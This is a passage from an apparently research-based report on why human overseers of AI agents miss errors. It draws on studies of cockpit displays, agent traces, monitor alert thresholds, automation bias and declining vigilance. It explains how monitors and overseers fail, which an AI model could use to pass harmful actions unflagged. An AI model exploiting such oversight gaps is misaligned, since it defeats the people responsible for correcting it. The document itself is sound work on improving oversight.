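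Eight pilots are too few to settle the matter. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft entering the runway. Pilots missed 36% of the events outside the aircraft with a head-up display and 27% without one. For events inside the cockpit, the difference wasn't statistically reliable. An earlier meta-analysis, which the paper cites, found that head-up displays improved performance on most tasks but made pilots worse at detecting very rare events. A team that tested such a display only on routine flying would have concluded that it improved performance.

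One result doesn't fit the usual account that tunnelling is worst for complete surprises. Pilots missed 37% of the first unexpected events in an experiment with a head-up display and 48% without, a difference that could be chance. They clearly missed more with the head-up display only for later events, at 40% against 28%. Wickens and colleagues suggest this is because several of the studies without a head-up display used a "highway in the sky", an instrument-panel display that draws the route as a path through the air, which kept the pilots' eyes down. If so, the comparison was partly between two absorbing displays. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, also found that pilots detected fewer unusual events when the cockpit had advanced displays, including highways in the sky, graphical route displays and datalink, which delivers messages as text.

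Wickens and colleagues also tested a version of SEEV that predicts whether people notice an event. Its predictions correlated at 0.73 with the miss rates in the studies, so it explained about half of the variation. This suggests that the properties that determine where people look also explain much of what they miss.

Part of the remainder may come from how people group what they see. Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, found that people treat display elements that move together as a single object, and that this is enough to keep their attention on that object. Head-up symbols move together against the outside scene. The lines of a scrolling trace also move together, next to code that stays still, so an overseer might find it harder to shift attention away from the trace than SEEV predicts. This is an extrapolation from cockpit displays,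 and a trace beside a diff does not overlap it the way head-up symbols overlap the outside scene.

### How close the trace should be

Tunnelling is a reason to keep the trace away from the code. But an overseer who has to compare a line of the plan with a function benefits from having them together, as the experiments with bars and shapes showed. The proximity compatibility principle covers both cases. *Information Access Effort*, by Warden, Wickens and colleagues, explains that information people have to combine should be close together, and information they have to focus on by itself should be separate.

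The principle balances the effort of scanning between separate displays against the clutter of overlapping ones, which makes each harder to read. When two displays are within about 3 degrees of each other, people can take in both without moving their eyes. Up to 20 or 25 degrees they move only their eyes, and beyond that they also turn their heads. Two panels whose centres are 30 centimetres apart on a monitor 60 centimetres away are about 28 degrees apart, so people may have to turn their heads to look between a side-by-side diff and trace.

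The evidence for the principle is mixed. In the earlier meta-analysis of head-up displays, the benefit was larger when pilots had to combine the display with the scene, for instance when a symbol pointed to an object on the runway. But Warden and colleagues did not find the predicted pattern in their experiment. They gave 26 students an augmented-reality headset and two tasks. The students judged whether a number was above or below 45 in one task, and whether the difference between two numbers was above or below 37 in the other. The number they had to find appeared 2, 16, 32 or 50 degrees to the right of where they were looking.

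Over the full range, distance had no reliable effect on speed or accuracy in either task, even though it should have hurt the second task more because that task required combining two numbers. Errors rose slightly between 2 and 16 degrees, where students mostly relied on eye movements. Farther out, they turned their heads and did as well as before.

The students knew that a number was about to appear and had to find it to answer, whereas an overseer has to decide that a second look is worth the effort. Warden and colleagues cite a simulated programming task in which people relied on imperfect memory to avoid a mouse click or an eye movement. An overseer who read the plan two minutes ago may do the same, and check the function against what they remember. If so, distance would lead overseers to skip comparisons, which a test of speed and accuracy on required comparisons can't detect.

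### Watching an agent on a split screen

Agents that operate a web browser often show their plan as text in one panel and their live actions in another. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, used this layout to test whether people notice manipulative web designs while supervising an agent. They built 16 websites with one manipulative design each, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. The researchers did not tell participants the study was about manipulation.

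Eight participants described switching between the plan and the actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess the agent's reasons. One watched the agent choose a product and assumed it had picked the cheapest. Working out an agent's reasons leaves a person less attention for details on the page, such as a ticked box in the corner.

Participants also noticed less manipulation when they supervised. They said they had noticed none after 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The 22 participants did eight tasks under each condition, so the difference is about 12 answers out of 176, which is weak evidence by itself.

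Participants nevertheless avoided more of the manipulations when supervising. According to the paper's text, they did better in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in ten, ties in four and declines in two. In all four ties, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one of the declines, from 100% to 91%, was probably due to one person.

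Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. Participants often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping past the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations that they hadn't identified. The agent probably deserves some of the credit too. In an earlier phase with nobody supervising, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and paused to ask the user about the other five. Averaging the published rates gives this comparison:

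| Manipulations | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 where Operator paused to ask | 33% | 54% |

On the first 11, supervisors could succeed by letting the agent continue. On the other five, they had to make the decision themselves, and they got it wrong nearly half the time, even though the agent was waiting for their answer.

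The researchers attribute the drop in awareness to attentional tunnelling. Four participants admitted looking only at the product the agent selected and missing manipulative claims about the others. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from interviews and questionnaires, and the study didn't record eye movements. Participants also watched recordings that they could pause or skip, but they couldn't scroll the page or open another tab, which limited what they could see. Since every supervised task used the split screen, the study can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of handing over the task.

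Tang and colleagues propose putting the agent's reasoning on the web page, as highlights and short status notes. That would reduce switching between the trace and the page. It would also resemble a head-up display, so designers would need to test whether people miss unexpected things on the page behind the highlights.

### Checking a finished run

People in the split-screen study missed some things because the display moved quickly. Reviewing a finished run removes the time pressure, but people still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and shows its steps, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

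The first study used the ordinary trace. Participants ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One person added two side dishes to the pizza order, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two. On the aquarium task, 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

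The participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter formats. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation format explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It then listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. Participants saw finished answers and judged whether they were correct.

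| Format | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments when the answer was right | Average time when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried them out properly. The specification draws attention to the answer and to choices people might disagree with.

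The ranking is tentative, though. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each format also had its own tasks, so the specification's may have been easier. People spent longest on the specification and opened the original trace eight times with it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of the benefit may have come from more checking.

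For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. They compared this design with the ordinary trace in a test with 12 new participants. Each person judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

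With the new design, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). Participants who missed an error were more confident in their mistaken judgment with the new design (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale, g = 0.85).

The published averages are possible only if participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because false alarms, meaning correct answers that participants rejected, fell from two with the ordinary trace to zero with the other interface.

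With 12 people, all of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on either. Only the interval for confidence after a missed error, 0.01 to 1.88, excludes zero, and it barely does. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks explain the confidence result. They had prepared the specifications by hand to match the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

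Confidence matters because it affects what an overseer does next. An unsure overseer might run another test or ask a colleague. One who accepts the refund bug with more confidence is less likely to do either, even if the interface hasn't changed the chance of accepting it.

### When an explanation is worth reading

In years of studies before agents produced long traces, researchers repeatedly found that explaining an AI's answers did not stop people from accepting wrong ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people choose between doing the task alone, using the explanation to check the AI's answer, and accepting the answer without checking, by weighing the effort of each against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they have no reason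 to use it.

Suppose an overseer needs five minutes to check a function from the diff alone, and the agent's trace takes two minutes to read. If the trace identifies the lines that handle refunds, the check might take only one minute, for a total of three. If the trace only restates the plan, the check still takes five minutes, for a total of seven, and the overseer has more reason to approve without checking.

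Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. The route made no reliable difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, because they took too much work to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

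In an exploratory test, 15 people saw a route that turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. In a separate study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow. This is consistent with good explanations saving effort, and it suggests that an added display, such as a highlighted route through a large maze, can reduce a person's work even though it gives them more to look at.

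An agent's trace may not reveal errors as reliably as those routes did. Every wrong route contained a visible mistake, so checking it was certain to reveal the error. The refund bug doesn't show up as a visible mistake in the trace, so the overseer could read every line and still have the whole check to do. Most traces are also more like the written directions than the highlighted route, because the reader has to match each sentence to a place in the work.

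Detail about a model's reasoning can even make errors harder to notice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction could become less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the reasoning instead of the case. It also cites a more encouraging finding that inconsistencies within an explanation led people to rely less on wrong answers specifically. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning helps when it contains a visible sign of the error and otherwise mainly gives people something else to read.

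### When the parts of the advice agree

A dashboard can also break an agent's conclusion into parts, for example by showing separate assessments of the code, the tests and the plan. An overseer might hope to catch errors where these assessments disagree. Mishra and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined recommendation, and others saw all three. Half of each group also saw written explanations.

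The researchers chose the cars so that the combined recommendation was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the recommendation more likely to be correct.

Showing people the separate assessments made them more willing to follow the AI. They accepted correct recommendations more often (75% instead of 70%) but rejected wrong ones less often (36% instead of 42%). The change came from cars on which the assessments agreed, because people treated agreement as confirmation. For those cars, people who saw the separate assessments rejected 25% of wrong recommendations, while people who did not see them rejected 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, people did not treat this as a warning, and showing them the disagreement changed almost nothing.

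People made the right decision 61.8% of the time with the combined recommendation alone and 66.9% with the fuller displays, which gave separate assessments and explanations. The higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the fuller displays were an improvement. The AI was better at the task than the participants, and anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, so anything that made people more compliant also made them more accurate.

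Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the published rates, rises only from about 0.31 with the simplest display to 0.38 with the fullest, so people became hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. The criterion, calculated from the same rates, rises from 0.31 to 0.56, so they became more reluctant to reject the AI's advice, like the lenient overseer in the earlier table.

Explanations had a milder effect than the separate assessments. They raised acceptance of correct recommendations by about the same amount, but rejection of wrong ones fell only from 40% to 38%, which could be chance. Mishra and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that explanations helped people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments on each trial, so we can't tell whether people ignored the disagreements or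 never noticed them. The participants were ordinary car buyers, and they received no feedback that could have taught them what disagreement meant.

The assessments of the photographs and the specifications came from separate requests to the same model, so they could share mistakes. A plan, a function and a set of tests written by one agent could also share mistakes. In the refund example, a dashboard that showed the code and the tests in agreement would present one mistake as two pieces of evidence. The overseer would learn more from one test written by someone else, or from working out one customer's bill by hand.

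## How alerts and automated checks change where people look

Many interfaces direct the overseer's attention with an automated monitor, which raises an alert when one of the agent's actions looks dangerous. A good alert can save hours of reading, but having a monitor also changes what people do when there is no alert, and that is when they miss problems.

### From threshold to response

Suppose the monitor gives each action a risk score and alerts the overseer when the score passes a threshold. The overseer has to notice the alert, look at the action, decide whether the alert is right, and allow the action or stop it. If the score stays below the threshold, no alert appears, and the overseer has to decide whether to look anyway.

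Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance means acting on an alert as if the problem were real, as when an overseer stops a payment because a red flag appears. Reliance means acting as if all is well because there is no alert, as when an overseer lets forty unflagged file edits through without opening them.

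How much a person should comply with a monitor's alerts depends on what share of them are real, while how much they should rely on its silence depends on what share of unflagged actions are harmful. These two shares can be very different for the same monitor. Say an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 49 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are real. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate on them produces more false alerts than there are harmful actions. Of the 941 or so actions that raise no alert, one is harmful, or about 0.1%.

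This overseer has good reason to doubt each alert and very little reason to suspect any particular unflagged action. Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The table below assumes that the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, so the monitor's sensitivity (d′) is about 2.93 at every threshold.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful actions among the unflagged |
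|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 5 | 81% | 5.7 in 995 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 17 | 42% | 2.7 in 983 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 58 | 15% | 1.0 in 941 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 208 | 5% | 0.2 in 792 |

Going from the third row to the fourth adds about 150 alerts and catches less than one more harmful action. In the first row, the alerts are believable, but the monitor misses more than half of the harmful actions. Designers have to decide which row suits their product. Their choice affects the overseer because people adjust to the kind of error they encounter.

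### What each kind of error does to attention

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where 39 student pilots looked as they flew a simulated drone. As in the drone study described earlier, the pilots navigated, searched a camera image and watched gauges, this time for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. A third group had an alert system that gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's system gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The experimenters told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

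| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the camera image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The first two rows cover quiet periods, so they show reliance. Pilots with perfect alerts mostly ignored the gauges and spent the time on the camera image. Pilots whose aid missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid. But when an alert sounded, they looked within 4 seconds, so they still complied with alerts.

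False alarms slowed that first look to 16 seconds, hardly faster than with no alert. Those pilots then took about seven seconds longer to respond, apparently because they were checking the alert against the gauges. This "cry wolf" effect delayed responses to real failures as well as to false alarms.

Under heavy load, pilots detected fewer failures with either imperfect aid than without one. The aids were wrong unusually often, and each group had only about ten pilots. The differences in the delay and in detection under load were statistically clear, but some differences in gaze were not.

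Pilots who heard false alarms also looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with perfect alerts. They would have had no reason to look more if false alarms damaged only compliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students and alerts that made many more errors. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while doing some mental arithmetic to work out whether a gauge had left its safe range. Of 80 trials, 40 contained a failure. One aid caught all 40 but added 32 false alarms, while another gave no false alarms but caught only 8 failures.

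Students with the first aid did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect aid, even on trials with no alert or failure, evidently because they were checking the gauge when they didn't need to. Their sensitivity to failures was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for students with no aid. Misses did less harm in this experiment. Students whose aid missed failures had a sensitivity of 2.61, which was not reliably different from that of students with no aid. Other experiments have found that misses also weaken compliance, so the two responses overlap more than their definitions suggest.

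People also find it hard to ignore a warning they know is useless. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students judged visual signals with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how good the indicator was, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. They had the most trouble when the warning was integrated with the information they were judging. A red mark inside a diff might therefore keep influencing an overseer who no longer believes it, and would be easier to disregard in a side panel.

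### Missing what the monitor misses

The students in Dixon's experiment who had the miss-prone aid agreed with it on only 5% of its misses. They expected misses and saw them often, so they kept checking. When a monitor seldom misses, people have much less reason to check, so they are more likely to overlook its rare misses.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that this can happen. In four 30-minute sessions, people steered with a joystick, managed fuel, and supervised software that monitored a set of gauges. The main experiment, described in detail in an earlier account by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 participants and 16 gauge malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The software normally corrected a malfunction itself.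 When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice.

For some participants, the software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, and for others it caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. People with the alternating software were soon catching over 80% of the malfunctions it missed, far more than people whose software had a constant rate. When the experimenters switched the software off for the final 20 minutes, the constant-rate participants improved but still didn't catch up.

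Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when software's behaviour doesn't change, people form a view of it early and each further encounter reinforces that view. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It is harder to establish whether the participants checked too little, because the experimenters had told them that the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should focus on steering and fuel.

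In the 1993 article, people who had only the gauges to supervise detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other things to do, as the user of an AI agent nearly always does.

### The gauge events that nobody announced

Parasuraman's participants all had automation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether people would have missed the same events without automation. All 80 students in the study kept a symbol on a moving target, reported each time they passed a marker on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

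The markers and gauges produced 100 events. The aid gave no announcement for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but the published average implies 59%.)

Psychologists call both kinds of mistake automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction when other information contradicts it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

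The published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reports in its summary that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed. The averages in the NASA report give a fuller picture:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
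| 6 that it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last figure for wrong instructions is the total minus the other two. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. If all events matter equally, the students were better off with it. A team overseeing an AI agent may not weigh events equally, because the harmful actions a monitor misses could be the worst ones.

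Too much faith in the aid doesn't fully explain the omissions, because students underrated it and still missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce. They thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Omissions were more common among students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map, with a correlation of 0.44. That feeling may have caused the omissions or may just describe them.

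Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Skitka told some students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, and taught others about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. None of these measures reduced omission errors, and neither did adding a second person, who shared the monitoring while also doing multiplication problems.

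Teaching students about the two errors did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. A trained person can be suspicious of an instruction on the screen, but an omission error begins when there is nothing on the screen to question. The EU AI Act's clause on over-reliance aims to make overseers aware of the tendency, but that awareness may help only when the monitor has flagged something.

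### More work, fewer checks

Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, studied how people's checking changes when they get busier. Thirty people did several drone-control tasks at once, and an AI system helped with one of them by raising alerts and giving basic explanations of what it had perceived. Every participant worked at three levels of workload, with the AI-assisted task given either low or high priority, for a total of six conditions. The researchers measured how often participants noticed the AI's misses, identified its false alerts, used its explanations, and let it reroute automatically.

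As workload rose, participants did worse on the AI-assisted task and relied more on the AI, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer alerts, even though many were false. Alami and colleagues regard relying on the alerts as proper offloading, but the drop in verification made it riskier.

The result looks different from the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms made drone pilots slow to respond, but both can be true. Someone who gets a doubtful alert can investigate it, ignore it or act on it, and investigating takes the most time. An overseer in a hurry may therefore act on alerts they don't believe. With an AI agent, that might mean refusing every flagged action, which is safe but stops useful work, or accepting whatever fix the monitor proposes.

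Participants' use of the explanations varied with the task's priority but not significantly with workload, so people who were short of time didn't substitute explanations for checking. An overseer who treats the security of the agent's work as a side issue may leave the explanation closed even with plenty of time. In the 2024 dissertation *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, Alami also found that training reduced blind reliance on AI recommendations. That fits Skitka's finding about wrong instructions better than her finding about missing ones.

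Looking less at an automated task doesn't always mean trusting the automation more. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, cite earlier work in which people under heavier load looked less often at a display that imperfect automation was helping them with, but also reported less trust in the automation. They were presumably too busy to look. A manager who saw only the eye-tracking data might wrongly conclude that they trusted the automation too much.

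Automation can also make it harder to return to a task. *Effects of Human–Automation Authority Allocation on Multitasking Performance under Workload Conditions* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing control in a simulated cockpit, in an experiment with 69 people. Sharing authority with the automation helped when the workload rose, but it delayed re-engagement when the workload fell again, and people who had kept the lead then did better. An overseer who leaves the checking to a monitor when busy may likewise be slow to resume it afterwards, and the same concern applies to classifiers that replace approval prompts.

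### Cues and the things they leave out

An alert often includes a location, such as a highlighted line of code. Psychologists call this attention cueing, and a simple model of visual search shows why it saves so much time. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, uses the model to compare searches with and without cues. If a person looks through N items one at a time and stops on finding the target, the average search time is

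ST = a + tN/2

where t is the time needed to inspect one item and a is the time needed to confirm and respond. A cue that always marks the right item reduces this to a + t. If there is no target, the person has to inspect everything, which takes a + tN.

Suppose an agent has changed 20 functions, and an overseer needs 30 seconds to inspect each one and 10 seconds to respond. Finding a single bug takes a little over five minutes on average without a cue and 40 seconds with a perfect one. But the overseer rarely knows that there is only one bug. Making sure there are no others still means inspecting all 20 functions, which takes just over ten minutes, and an overseer who finds the flagged bug in 40 seconds may feel finished after reading one function.

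Warden tested cues in three experiments, using a desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality scene. Participants searched for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that never had one. Cues made the search more efficient in all three experiments. People tended to follow a cue even when it was wrong, slightly more so when two cues appeared together.

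There was also a trend for people with cues to miss the high-priority target. This result matters most for oversight but is the least certain, since a trend could be chance. It is consistent with the behaviour of the shoppers described earlier, who looked only at the product an agent had selected. A monitor that highlights a clumsy but harmless database query could draw the overseer's attention away from a refund bug three functions below, while making the overseer feel well supported.

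### When checking less makes sense

Someone who stops checking a reliable monitor may be using their time well. Suppose that each check in the base-rate example takes a minute and always catches a harmful action. Checking every alert takes about an hour and finds nine harmful actions, or one every six and a half minutes. Checking every unflagged action takes nearly 16 hours and finds one. That would be worth the time if the action leaked a customer database, but not if it only misnamed a file.

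Missing an error doesn't by itself prove complacency, because even the best policy lets some errors through. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) sensibly include the word "apparent" when they write of operators' "apparent over-reliance".

People can also use the attention they withdraw from an automated task to do other tasks better. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three cockpit tasks at a time. People steered better when the software handled the gauges or the fuel, and monitored the gauges better when it handled the steering or the fuel, although practice reduced the benefit. This fits the idea that people were moving their attention to where it was needed.

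Two other results are harder to explain as good allocation of attention. In the complacency experiment, the software that caught 9 of 16 malfunctions left 7 for the person in every block, and the software that caught 14 left 2. A sensible supervisor would check the worse software more often and catch a larger share of what it missed. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the share they caught, though they were small enough that the experiment could have missed a real difference. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it and rated the work as equally difficult, so neither result suggests that they had moved their attention from the gauges to something more useful.

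Even an overseer who wants to allocate attention sensibly has trouble learning how much to check. Someone who looks only at alerts sees the monitor's false alarms but not its misses, so a bad monitor can look the same as a good one. Spot checks help less than one might expect. In the base-rate example, checking 50 unflagged actions at random gives about a 5% chance of finding the one harmful action the monitor missed. If the monitor got worse and missed five of the ten harmful actions, 50 checks would still have only a 24% chance of finding any, so most overseers would see a clean sample and reasonably relax.

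To distinguish complacency from sensible allocation of attention, an experimenter would need to tell participants how often the monitor misses errors, the penalty for a missed error and the value of their time, and calculate how often they should check. The experimenter could then vary the miss rate or the penalty while keeping the workload the same. If either increased, sensible overseers would check more, while complacent ones would still check too little. Sensible overseers would also do better on their other work when they checked less. Neither the Parasuraman experiment nor the Skitka experiment set a penalty for a missed gauge event, so neither shows how often participants should have checked.

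The experimenter would also have to record what people opened and looked at, because someone can read the refund change and still miss the plus sign. Telling that person to check more often wouldn't help, since they had already read the change.

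## Repeated approvals, rare errors and the decline of attention over time

An overseer who has approved dozens of harmless changes may miss a wrong sign in a later one because of the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time. The rarity of errors can also be the cause, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, even if they have just started looking. Approval prompts resemble experiments on rare targets more than long watches, which affects which remedies are likely to help.

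### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job. People watched a pointer move in regular jumps around a plain white background and had to report occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell sharply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly.

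According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that reminding overseers to concentrate may not help.

Attention can fade much faster than it did in Mackworth's experiment. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 800 milliseconds, and respond to the one in ten shown for 1,120. Detection falls within three minutes. The smooth curves of declining attention in textbooks are averages over many people, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow them. A break every half hour would therefore suit some overseers and tasks much better than others.

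The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely an artefact of laboratory experiments, in which people do dull tasks they didn't choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines in realistic studies of automated driving and surveillance. Hancock's point may still matter for overseeing AI agents, since a developer supervising their own project has more reason to stay interested than an employee assigned to watch someone else's agent.

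### Exhaustion or boredom

One explanation for the decrement is that watching for rare events is hard work, which uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Some experiments support this by finding steeper declines when the task is harder or people are short of sleep. Another explanation is that watching is boring, so attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. People report more such thoughts as a task goes on, and some experiments find that they perform better when the task is more varied or they have a second task.

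A live trace should speed up the decline in attention if exhaustion causes it, but might slow the decline if boredom does. One study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found a pronounced decline at low and high mental load but none at an intermediate level. That result would fit both explanations, but other researchers haven't always been able to repeat it.

Newer theories assume that people keep the same mental resources throughout a task but direct them differently over time. The resource-control account holds that the mind wanders by default and that people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task. The opportunity-cost account holds that people continually, though not necessarily consciously, weigh the task against other things they could be doing. An overseer who has seen nothing wrong for an hour has little reason to think another minute of watching will be worth more than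 answering an email.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for all the evidence. They point to recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance, which is hard to explain if people have simply run out of mental resources. However, Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewards helped only briefly, as one might expect if people really were tired.

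### What gets worse during a watch

A fall in detections can come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and psychologists have disagreed about which since 1963. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report signals but no worse at distinguishing them. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a version of the clock test, found that sensitivity itself fell. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions seemed to favour Mackworth and Taylor's view, since sensitivity declined in the vast majority of them.

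Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such declines in sensitivity could be artefacts. People rarely raise false alarms in a typical vigilance task. If they become stricter about what they report as a signal, their hits fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, so their calculated sensitivity drops even though their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

To test this, they had people watch a series of words for names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms than household objects did. When the researchers compared only responses to the four-legged creatures and these lures, people still became stricter about responding over time, but their sensitivity did not fall.

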